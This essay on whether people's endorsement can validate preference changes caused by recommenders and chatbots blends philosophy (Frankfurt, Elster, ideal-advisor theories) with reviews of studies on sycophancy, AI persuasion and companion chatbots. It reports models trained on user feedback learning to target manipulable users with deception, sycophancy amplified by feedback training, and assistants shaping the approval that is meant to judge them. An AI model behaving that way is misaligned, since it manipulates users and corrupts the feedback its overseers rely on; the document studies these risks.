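The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire, as lecture notes from Pomona College explain. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for drugs so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take any. If the doctor also wanted the craving to make him take the drugs, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

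Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. One wishes he did not want the drug, one has never considered the matter, and one is delighted to be addicted. A system that learned only from their behaviour could not tell them apart. Frankfurt distinguishes them by whether each man wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. The delighted addict could not stop if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will.

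This account ignores how the approval arose, which is a problem for designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups it with "coherentist" theories, which hold that people govern themselves if their motives fit their own point of view, regardless of where that point of view came from. An app that made someone compulsive would therefore meet the account's standard if it also made them glad to be compulsive.

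It is also unclear why second-order desires should be decisive, since people can have desires about those too. Frankfurt later answered that people need only be satisfied with their motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". But a sufficiently absorbing feed might produce that satisfaction.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, thinks the origin of a preference matters. His chapter *Sour grapes* (2016) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we count only satisfied wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The foreword to Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme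 case, in which preferences adapt to everything and anything we do satisfies them. Similarly, a news app might drop long investigations because few people click on them. Readers who gradually stopped wanting investigations would then say in a survey that they missed nothing.

Adaptation is not always a mistake, though. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. For example, a runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, but her new preference doesn't need correcting.

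### An advisor with full information

Other philosophers define a person's good by what a better-informed version of them would want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains why we should ask what this informed self would advise the actual person to do, rather than what it would want for itself. The simpler test of what it would want for itself works for someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, because they would not want it if fully informed. But the test fails for someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times, because their fully informed self would already know them and would not want to look them up. Peter Railton's 1986 version defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he were vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

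Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed something similar in 2004 as a way to choose goals for very advanced AI, and called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In his comments on the same article, he compares the problem to chess. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but a definition of winning lets it search for them. For people, he suggests the following:

1. The AI builds a model that predicts how a person makes decisions.
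2. It separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe about the world.
3. It replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again, perhaps with more time to think.

The person reaching for bleach then gets water. Railton's account defines a person's good, so it has to give the right answer in every case. CEV is only a method of finding out what that good is, so it can be somewhat inaccurate and still succeed.

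The second step is the hardest. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even favouring simpler models does not rule out absurd explanations of behaviour, such as that people consistently choose what they least want.

### Objections to the advisor

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four of Sobel's objections:

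- **Too many voices.** A person's outlook changes over time, so the informed versions of them at 20 and at 60 may give conflicting advice.
- **Amnesia.** Someone may have to live a life to judge it, and living one life can prevent them from experiencing another without bias. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be a poor guide to what living it was like.
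- **Madness.** This process might drive the advisor insane.
- **Better off dead.** An advisor used to near-perfection might find ordinary life so limited that it recommended death.

In reply, the article proposes that the AI simulate many versions of the person, who start at different ages and develop in different ways, and that some of them form a parliament. Voting and trading give the members a way to settle disagreements, and no version has to live more than one life. However, no member can compare every life, and the last objection still applies. If most of a person's possible lives would end in madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad too.

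Yudkowsky would have the advisor predict each life without taking on its desires. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he does not count that as a reason to give him any. He traces the last objection, that ordinary life would look like a terrible loss to the advisor, to the way people judge outcomes as gains or losses from what they are used to, and weigh losses 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. A consistent advisor would judge the outcomes themselves, so it would not see ordinary life that way.

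His reply to the amnesia problem has a drawback for our purposes. If the advisor judges future lives by a person's current values, its judgments will reflect any changes an AI system has already made to those values.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raises two further objections, which Norlin (1995) reviews. First, people may not care what their advisor wants. A tactless man's advisor needs empathy to understand how the man's remarks hurt his friends, but the man himself may have none, and so no interest in what an empathetic version of him would recommend. Second, the advisor may be impossible. Fully appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness takes two different kinds of person, and anyone who could be both might have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

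Norlin answers that Rosati has not proved such an advisor impossible, and that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisors who know everything. They would not apply to an advisor who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. A company could also come closer to creating this kind of advisor, for example by giving a reader accurate information and quiet time to think.

### Choices that change the chooser

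People sometimes cannot get information when they most need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, asks us to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. All our friends and relatives have done it and say it is wonderful. But they are judging as vampires, and we cannot know what it is like until we become one.

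Like the vampires, people who have adopted a new habit have both experience of it and altered tastes. If 90% of people who use an AI companion for a year say that it improved their lives, their approval does not show whether they discovered something that non-users cannot appreciate or acquired the standards by which the companion looks good.

In one reply, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can change their values rationally. They often begin with an inkling that something is worth caring about, and they work towards caring about it. Someone bored by opera can reasonably keep listening because she suspects she is missing something. This account helps with changes that people pursue step by step, but less with a feed that changes someone who was not trying to change.

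Tomašev and colleagues draw a different lesson from Paul. If people often develop new values through experiences they could not have evaluated beforehand, a system that holds them to their present values may deny them those experiences. An endorsement test that relied only on people's judgment before they changed would have the same problem.

### The circularity

The most serious problem for endorsement arises when the system has influenced the person doing the endorsing. The argument runs as follows:

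1. The system influences what a person prefers.
2. It can also influence the beliefs and standards by which the person judges those preferences.
3. The person who reflects on the change is the one the system has influenced.
4. Their approval may therefore be another effect of the system.
5. So their approval alone does not show that the change is acceptable.

The experiment on X supports the first premise, at least for political priorities. For the second premise, Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. People's standards can also shift without AI. According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing changes preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Someone with no strong view about politics who spends six months reading about it may approve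 partly because of that reading.

Defenders of the ideal advisor can reject the third premise, because their judge is a hypothetical person with better information. This reply works when the influence depends on falsehoods. A fully informed Bob would presumably stop believing the conspiracy theories and regret the hours he spent on them. The reply works less well when the influence changes what someone enjoys or how much something bothers them. Alice could know every relevant fact about fast food and still no longer worry about her health. To remove that influence, designers would have to choose which earlier version of Alice to inform, and full information gives them no basis for that choice.

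People's approval can be well founded even if a system may have caused it, and everyone's standards come partly from parents, teachers and luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of incompatibilist theories on which any cause beyond our control undermines self-government. Designers who adopted that standard would have to distrust everybody's preferences, including those of the holdout population.

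Learning systems are a special case because their developers may reward them for approval. If an assistant's score depends on users saying that they are happy with how they have changed, it has an incentive to influence the judgement that is supposed to check it. Approval is better evidence when nobody has trained the system to obtain it, although the system could still produce approval as a side effect.

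### Asking a different judge

One solution is to ask the person before the system has influenced them. The earlier Alice would have been horrified, and the assistant could not have caused that reaction. But earlier selves can be ignorant or prejudiced. Derek's earlier self wants him to become a poet even if it makes him miserable, and someone who has never enjoyed jazz may see no reason to learn to like it.

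Requiring both selves to approve combines the two tests:

| Judge | Alice's fast food | Derek's life as a poet | A new taste for jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later self | Approves | Objects | Approves |
| Earlier self | Objects | Approves | May be indifferent |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Passes only if the earlier self would welcome it |

This gives plausible answers for Alice and Derek, but it also lets a compulsive gambler's present self veto recovery, as ParetoUD does. It also misses some bad changes. For example, a cult recruit can approve beforehand because members have misled her about what the cult involves, and approve afterwards because they have spent a year influencing her.

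A company can ask a holdout population, which the system has not influenced, to judge a preference change. Suppose the news app describes a reader who has come to prefer 50% more politics, and asks people whether they would be glad to change in this way. Among recommender users, 80% say yes, compared with 50% of the holdout population. Because the company assigned people at random, the recommender caused the 30-point gap in approval. The company can therefore measure part of the effect that the circularity argument describes.

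However, the recommender may have caused the gap by making people more forgiving of its effects, or they may have learned something true about following politics from using it. To help separate these explanations, the company could give both groups the same facts about how the change affects people's sleep, knowledge and time with friends. If holdout approval rose to 70% while approval among recommender users stayed at 80%, the facts would account for 20 points of the gap. The last 10 points could come from influence or from knowing what the change feels like, which no briefing can convey if Paul's argument is right.

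Letting outsiders judge also faces a philosophical objection. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while living it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them. On this view, holdout readers can help show whether the recommender influenced people's approval, but they have no authority to overrule that approval.

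### Judging how the change happened

Designers can avoid choosing who should judge a preference change by asking whether the change came about in an acceptable way. This approach has a basis in theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Christman and Mele, which hold that people govern themselves only if they can evaluate their motives and adjust them in response. Indoctrination can destroy this ability while leaving its victims content.

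In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Ammann judges legitimacy by how far people determine the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The sequence compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil a love of it. Finley watches video after video chosen by a recommender. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not. Ammann considers Finley's case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to change and the recommender may encourage compulsive viewing.

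This test has a practical advantage over asking users for approval because it does not rely on their own judgement of how they have changed. An auditor can check whether a feed told users falsehoods, hid the off switch or kept serving videos they had asked not to see. An auditor can also partly measure users' ability to reverse a change. The experiment on X suggests that an off switch alone may give people little control over a change that has already happened.

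The test can be too strict. A reader commenting on Ammann's argument compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might have good reason to commit to such a change, both by their present standards and on reflection. Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some good changes, such as making everyone instantly peaceful at the press of a button, but thinks the alternative is riskier.

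It can also be too lenient, because a weaker form of the circularity remains. People can have full control over a feed but never use that control because the feed has removed their wish to. A list of unacceptable methods also needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories which simply declare that some influences pervert reasoning do not explain why those influences do and others do not.

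### A budget for influence and a cap on regret

Kanwal and Tran's limits on how a system may change people include one based on causation and one based on endorsement. For the first, let Δ(t) be the distance between people's expected preferences at step t under the system and under a baseline policy. The influence budget requires that

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B limits the total and δ_max limits any single step. Suppose the news app's induced change is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 points over six months, a total of 20. If it then stays at 5, the total reaches 30 in month eight and exceeds a budget of B = 30 in month nine, although the app stopped moving readers further from the baseline after month five. Any lasting change eventually exhausts a fixed budget, so designers who want to permit a lifelong love of jazz must let the budget grow.

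Kanwal and Tran present the second condition as a limit on speed, but Δ(t) measures how far people are from the baseline, not how fast they move away from it. With δ_max at 5, a feed could shift readers by 4 points overnight and stay within the limit, while a drift of 6 points over ten years would break it. To limit speed, designers would have to cap the change in Δ from one step to the next.

The second limit caps regret:

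D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T is the person's preferences at T. D is high if the person, looking back, would judge that some readily available alternative would have been better.

This formula relies on the judgment of a person the system has already influenced. In Kanwal and Tran's model, each action the system takes can affect the person's next preferences, and θ_T is the last in that series. The system can therefore reduce regret either by giving people a life they have reason to approve of or by changing their preferences so that they approve of the life they got. Kanwal and Tran note that the judgment depends on when T falls, and that designers could require endorsement over a longer window. That would help only if the window included a time before much of the influence.

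Another of their limits has a similar weakness. It requires that people's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values not conflict too much. A system can meet this requirement by changing either people's habits or their values to fit the other. Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted, also meets it because he has no such conflict.

The budget can partly repair the regret cap, because it limits how far the system can shift the preferences used to measure regret. Suppose the cap is 2, and Alice's regret is 0 by her final preferences but 8 by her baseline preferences, the ones she would have had without the assistant. The regret cap alone allows this outcome. Now suppose the budget keeps her final preferences within 4 points of her baseline, and each point changes her regret by at most 0.5. Any outcome that meets both limits then has a regret of at most 2 + 4 ×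 0.5 = 4 by her baseline preferences, which rules out the outcome above.

This protection depends on regret changing smoothly as preferences change and on a budget that applies to each person, whereas Kanwal and Tran's budget compares averages. It also works by restricting all influence, including influence people would welcome, so it brings back some of the causal discounting that endorsement was meant to replace.

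### Standards for the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that designers should not make preferences the target of alignment, and not only because preferences change. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and they may have no common scale on which to weigh, say, loyalty against honesty. A theory of how to satisfy preferences consistently also doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable. The paper still supports learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put everything on one scale. For other tasks, it proposes that each system meet standards suited to its role, and that the people the system affects negotiate and agree on those standards.

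For a news recommender, such standards might include not misleading readers, covering a range of subjects and respecting requests to see less of something. The app can meet or fail these standards regardless of whether its readers approve of how they have changed, so the influenced reader is no longer the only judge. The standards would also permit welcome influence, such as a maths tutor helping pupils to enjoy algebra.

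The people who negotiate the standards may have used AI systems for years, so those systems could influence the standards through them. It should be harder for one company's product to sway an agreement among many people, some of whom use rival products or none. But if every product pushed in the same direction, negotiation would not correct for it. Role standards are also incomplete. They could forbid a news app to exploit a reader's anger, but they would not determine whether politics should make up 25% or 30% of what she sees. The app would still need some evidence of what she wants.

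### What a company can ask people

A company cannot consult an ideal advisor, but it can improve on a satisfaction survey taken in the middle of a scrolling session, most simply by asking users again after a week away from the recommender. The shifts that Simon and colleagues studied faded quickly, so approval that lasts the week is less likely to reflect a passing state.

Approval can last without being informed, so the company should also ask readers why they approve, as Keswani and colleagues recommend. A reader who says she now understands her council's budget gives better evidence of informed approval than one who says she is used to the app.

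Informed deliberation goes further by giving people relevant facts and time to consider them. There is evidence that this can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories shaped students' preferences about their education, and that correcting them changed those preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

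The second result measures beliefs, and an AI that can durably correct a false belief in a short conversation might also instil one. The system under evaluation should therefore not write the briefing or lead the discussion. For the news app, an independent group could prepare the same briefing for recommender users and holdout readers, with facts and arguments for and against following politics more closely. The company could then compare approval before and after the briefing in both sets of readers.

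An advance directive is a record, made ahead of time, of what someone wants in a future situation. The term comes from medicine, where a directive sets out the treatment a person would want if they became unable to decide. Alice's request that her assistant refuse to help with unhealthy food is an informal advance directive. Research on impatience explains why such requests can differ from later choices. Kanwal and Tran review findings that people often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards when both are far off, then take the smaller one as it comes within reach. Hunger and arousal also change what people want in the moment.

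These findings show that a directive captures something a click does not, but not that the directive is right. Alice may have been anxious when she made her request, or have since learned that one burger a week does her no harm. A reasonable compromise is to let people revise a directive, but only after a delay. For example, someone signing up for a news app could limit herself to 20 minutes of politics a day, and any increase would take effect the following week. The delay guards against decisions made in the middle of an online argument but not against months of gradual influence, so the app could also show her the reasons she gave at the start and ask whether they still hold.

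## Applying the methods to chatbots and assistants

Unlike the news app, which chooses among articles that other people wrote, a chatbot writes its own answers, so it can argue, give advice and reply to objections. Every conversation is different, and users' own messages help determine what they read. If one user gets more political answers than another, she may have asked more political questions. A chatbot also has no chronological version to serve as a baseline, because there are no answers to sort by date until someone asks a question.

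A probe menu still works, since a company can offer every group the same choices whatever they have talked about with the assistant. A post-period works less well because, even if both groups get the same assistant afterwards, they will ask it different things and read different answers.

The feedback also differs because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed how they judge it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. The answer persuades her to leave, and she rates it highly because leaving now seems right. Training on such ratings therefore resembles the final-reward objective.

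How much an assistant's influence on its raters matters depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate answers. They may stand in for the designers, supply evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A designer who uses raters as stand-ins can overrule a rating that seems to result from manipulation. If ratings are evidence, influence weakens them, as coaching weakens a witness's testimony. The hardest case is when raters have authority, because the system is then partly shaping the decisions that are meant to direct it.

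### How feedback training can reward influence

A chatbot can earn a high rating by agreeing with what a user already believes, which is called sycophancy, or by changing the user in a way that leads to higher ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a fairly precise account of how training increases sycophancy. It starts with a base model that gives each possible answer with some probability. Idealised training on a reward r multiplies each probability by exp(βr), where β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

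Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's mistaken belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Here Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(βr). Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreement and exp(βr) are positively correlated. Suppose the base model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeing answers get a reward of 1 while corrections get 0. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% if β = 1 and to 65% if β = 2.

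When training is light, comparing average rewards is enough to tell whether sycophancy will increase. It will if agreeing answers score higher than corrections. When training is intense, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

The bias in the reward comes from the raters and depends on the average log-odds of their preferences, so strong preferences count for more. Counting how often raters prefer agreement can therefore be misleading. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, and the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement is slightly negative, so the learned reward favours corrections.

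Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

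Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the example with β = 1, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and brings the share back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this minimal penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. Both need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. A model can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

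Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the misconception. If they are right, developers should give more weight to independent raters than to users' own ratings. Independent raters also would not have been influenced by weeks of using the chatbot they are judging.

The penalty covers only agreement with false beliefs, so it would not apply to a chatbot that makes someone prefer its company to that of friends without agreeing with anything false. But the covariance formula holds for any behaviour, so g could instead mark answers that make a user more likely to return. Training would make these answers more common if they tended to get higher rewards.

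Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

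A company that looks only at averages could easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users were susceptible and a chatbot changed the choices of half of them, the average would move by 1 percentage point, and a holdout might need about 30,000 people per group to detect it. The users were simulated, so the study does not show how often this happens with real people.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed what they said. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. The company's A/B tests had looked favourable because users seemed to like the update.

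Early ratings can also overstate how much people will like a chatbot later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate the long-term appeal of warmth.

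### Changes in political views

There is strong evidence that conversations with AI can change people's views. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model told to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points. In a follow-up of one experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

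The experiments also used influence itself as the reward. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

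Newer experiments followed people for longer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. They contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 rated the same political statements again:

| Effect on agreement, compared with control | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later |
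|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21p more than those who had chatted about something non-political. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect.

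These changes may be mostly changes in belief. Someone who supports a policy after reading that it will shorten hospital waiting lists may still want the same things as before. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, so people may have based some of their new views on false information.

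Having both groups read the same accurate briefing, as suggested for the news app's readers, could help test this. Any difference that remained afterward would be better evidence of changed preferences.

The persuasion experiments show only what AI can do when it is told to persuade, but assistants also influence people in ordinary use. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of people who discussed a personal matter such as health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. This is a change in behaviour but not necessarily in preferences, because people may follow advice that helps them get what they already wanted.

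### Changes in what people want

People's choice of whom to talk to about their problems is closer to a preference. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

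It would be easy to read this 25-point gap as the pull of AI, but people's earlier choices suggest otherwise. The published counts for the 944 people in the analysis give these figures:

| | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Talked to a stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap comes from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so. The questions asked before and after differed slightly, so the changes are approximate. The experiment had no group that talked to nobody, so it cannot show how much either conversation changed people.

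People's beliefs also changed. After talking to an AI, they rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. They may have wanted the same things from a listener as before and learned that an AI could provide them.

In a second study, done with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% in the non-personal group. The share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group and 1.5 points in the non-personal group.

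This is good evidence that the content of conversations matters. But the two groups differed by 11 points at the start, which is a lot for randomly assigned groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both groups used ChatGPT, so the study does not show how they would have changed without it.

Few trials last for weeks and include a group without a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or did no task. At the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their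 social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

Both comparisons are with the neutral AI, so they measure the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using a chatbot. The first comparison could not have used the group without AI, because the weekly question asked about each person's assigned chatbot. Including that group requires a question that people without a chatbot can also answer, such as whom they would turn to first after a family argument.

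In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika for ten minutes a day for 21 days while another group played word games. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company or someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. Participants rated what they wanted "right now", so their answers may reflect passing moods. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships, but 155 people finished the trial, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

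*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a wellbeing app reported better moods than a control group after six weeks, and their loneliness fell faster. These results suggest that an app can benefit people, but mood and loneliness are not preferences.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, with 2,028 UK adults, helps separate wanting from liking. People who talked to warm versions of the AI scored 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale of wanting future AI companionship than people who talked to cold versions (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Yet they found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed. Across all versions, about 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. A company that measured satisfaction only by whether people came back would count them as satisfied.

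Among people who had only one conversation, the researchers found no significant difference between users of the warm and cold versions in this wish a month later. Repeated use may therefore be necessary for a lasting effect, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

### A holdout with three groups

A company could measure an assistant's influence by randomly assigning new users to one of three groups. The first gets no assistant, the second gets an assistant without memory or personalisation, and the third gets the full product. After six months, everyone answers the same questions about whom they would turn to in several situations. The company also asks what they believe about each option, to help separate beliefs from preferences.

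Suppose 20% of people given no assistant would take a personal problem to an AI first, compared with 27% of those given the basic assistant and 30% of those given the full one. The middle column of the table shows the effects the company would measure in that case. The last column shows the effects it would measure if 40% of the group given no assistant used a rival assistant that influenced them as much as the full product would, raising that group's share to 24%.

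| Comparison | What it estimates | Nobody uses a rival | 40% of the first group use a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant against none | Having a basic assistant | 7 points | 3 points |
| Full assistant against basic | Adding memory and personalisation | 3 points | 3 points |
| Full assistant against none | Having the full product | 10 points | 6 points |

When people use rival assistants, the first estimate falls by more than half and the second doesn't change. In practice, the second would change too if people with the basic assistant used a rival that remembers them.

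It is hard to find a control group that hasn't already used AI. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Guingrich and Graziano note that the control group in an earlier trial used AI as it normally would. Many new users of an assistant will already have used others, so even if a first group of them stayed away from AI for six months, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of withdrawal.

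The 6-point estimate correctly measures what the company adds by offering its product in a world where rivals exist. To estimate the effect of having an assistant compared with having none, the company could record outside use and apply the same correction as for readers who switch feeds, which gives 6 / (100% − 40%) = 10 points. This correction is reliable only if the rival resembles the product under test. For the basic assistant, it turns 3 points into 5 instead of the correct 7, because the rival has memory and the basic assistant does not.

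So far, studies suggest that memory and personalisation add little to an assistant's influence. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, which mostly made no detectable difference. If this holds over months of real use, most of an assistant's influence will show up in the comparison with no assistant, which outside use distorts most. The effect of memory, being small, would also take more people to detect. In the example, the company needs about 3,500 people per group to detect the 3-point difference, but only about 290 to detect the 10-point one.

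Comparing the full assistant with the basic one also misses any influence they share, such as a flattering tone. A company could add a fourth group with a more neutral assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues made one by having a language model write an answer, then calling the model again to remove any language that validated the user. This may be the closest chatbot equivalent of a chronological feed, since users can ask the same questions without the feature being tested. It is still a designed baseline, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral.

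### What developers have published

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Google DeepMind, contains two of the three groups. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot had no personal information about people in one group, used earlier conversations with those in another, and used survey answers from those in the third. In all three of the study's groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and personalisation had no detectable effect on this.

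By the end, participants were also more willing to say that seeking care or friendship from a chatbot is acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues attribute many of the changes over time to repeated use. They checked that their results held after adjusting for participants' use of other AI systems, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so they cannot rule out that answering the same questions every day, or expecting the researchers to want a certain answer, caused some of the change.

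After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people with the ordinary one. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the researchers suggest that its different instructions may explain the gap. A company comparing a basic assistant with a full one should keep all other instructions the same, or it will mistake the effect of the instructions for the effect of memory.

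OpenAI's month-long study with Shi and colleagues measured preferences before and after, but everyone in it used ChatGPT. Anthropic has published an analysis of how people ask its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite for the finding that sycophancy is most common in conversations about relationships. That finding covers people's exposure to sycophancy but does not measure how it changes them. None of the three developers' studies compares users with people randomly assigned to go without the assistant.
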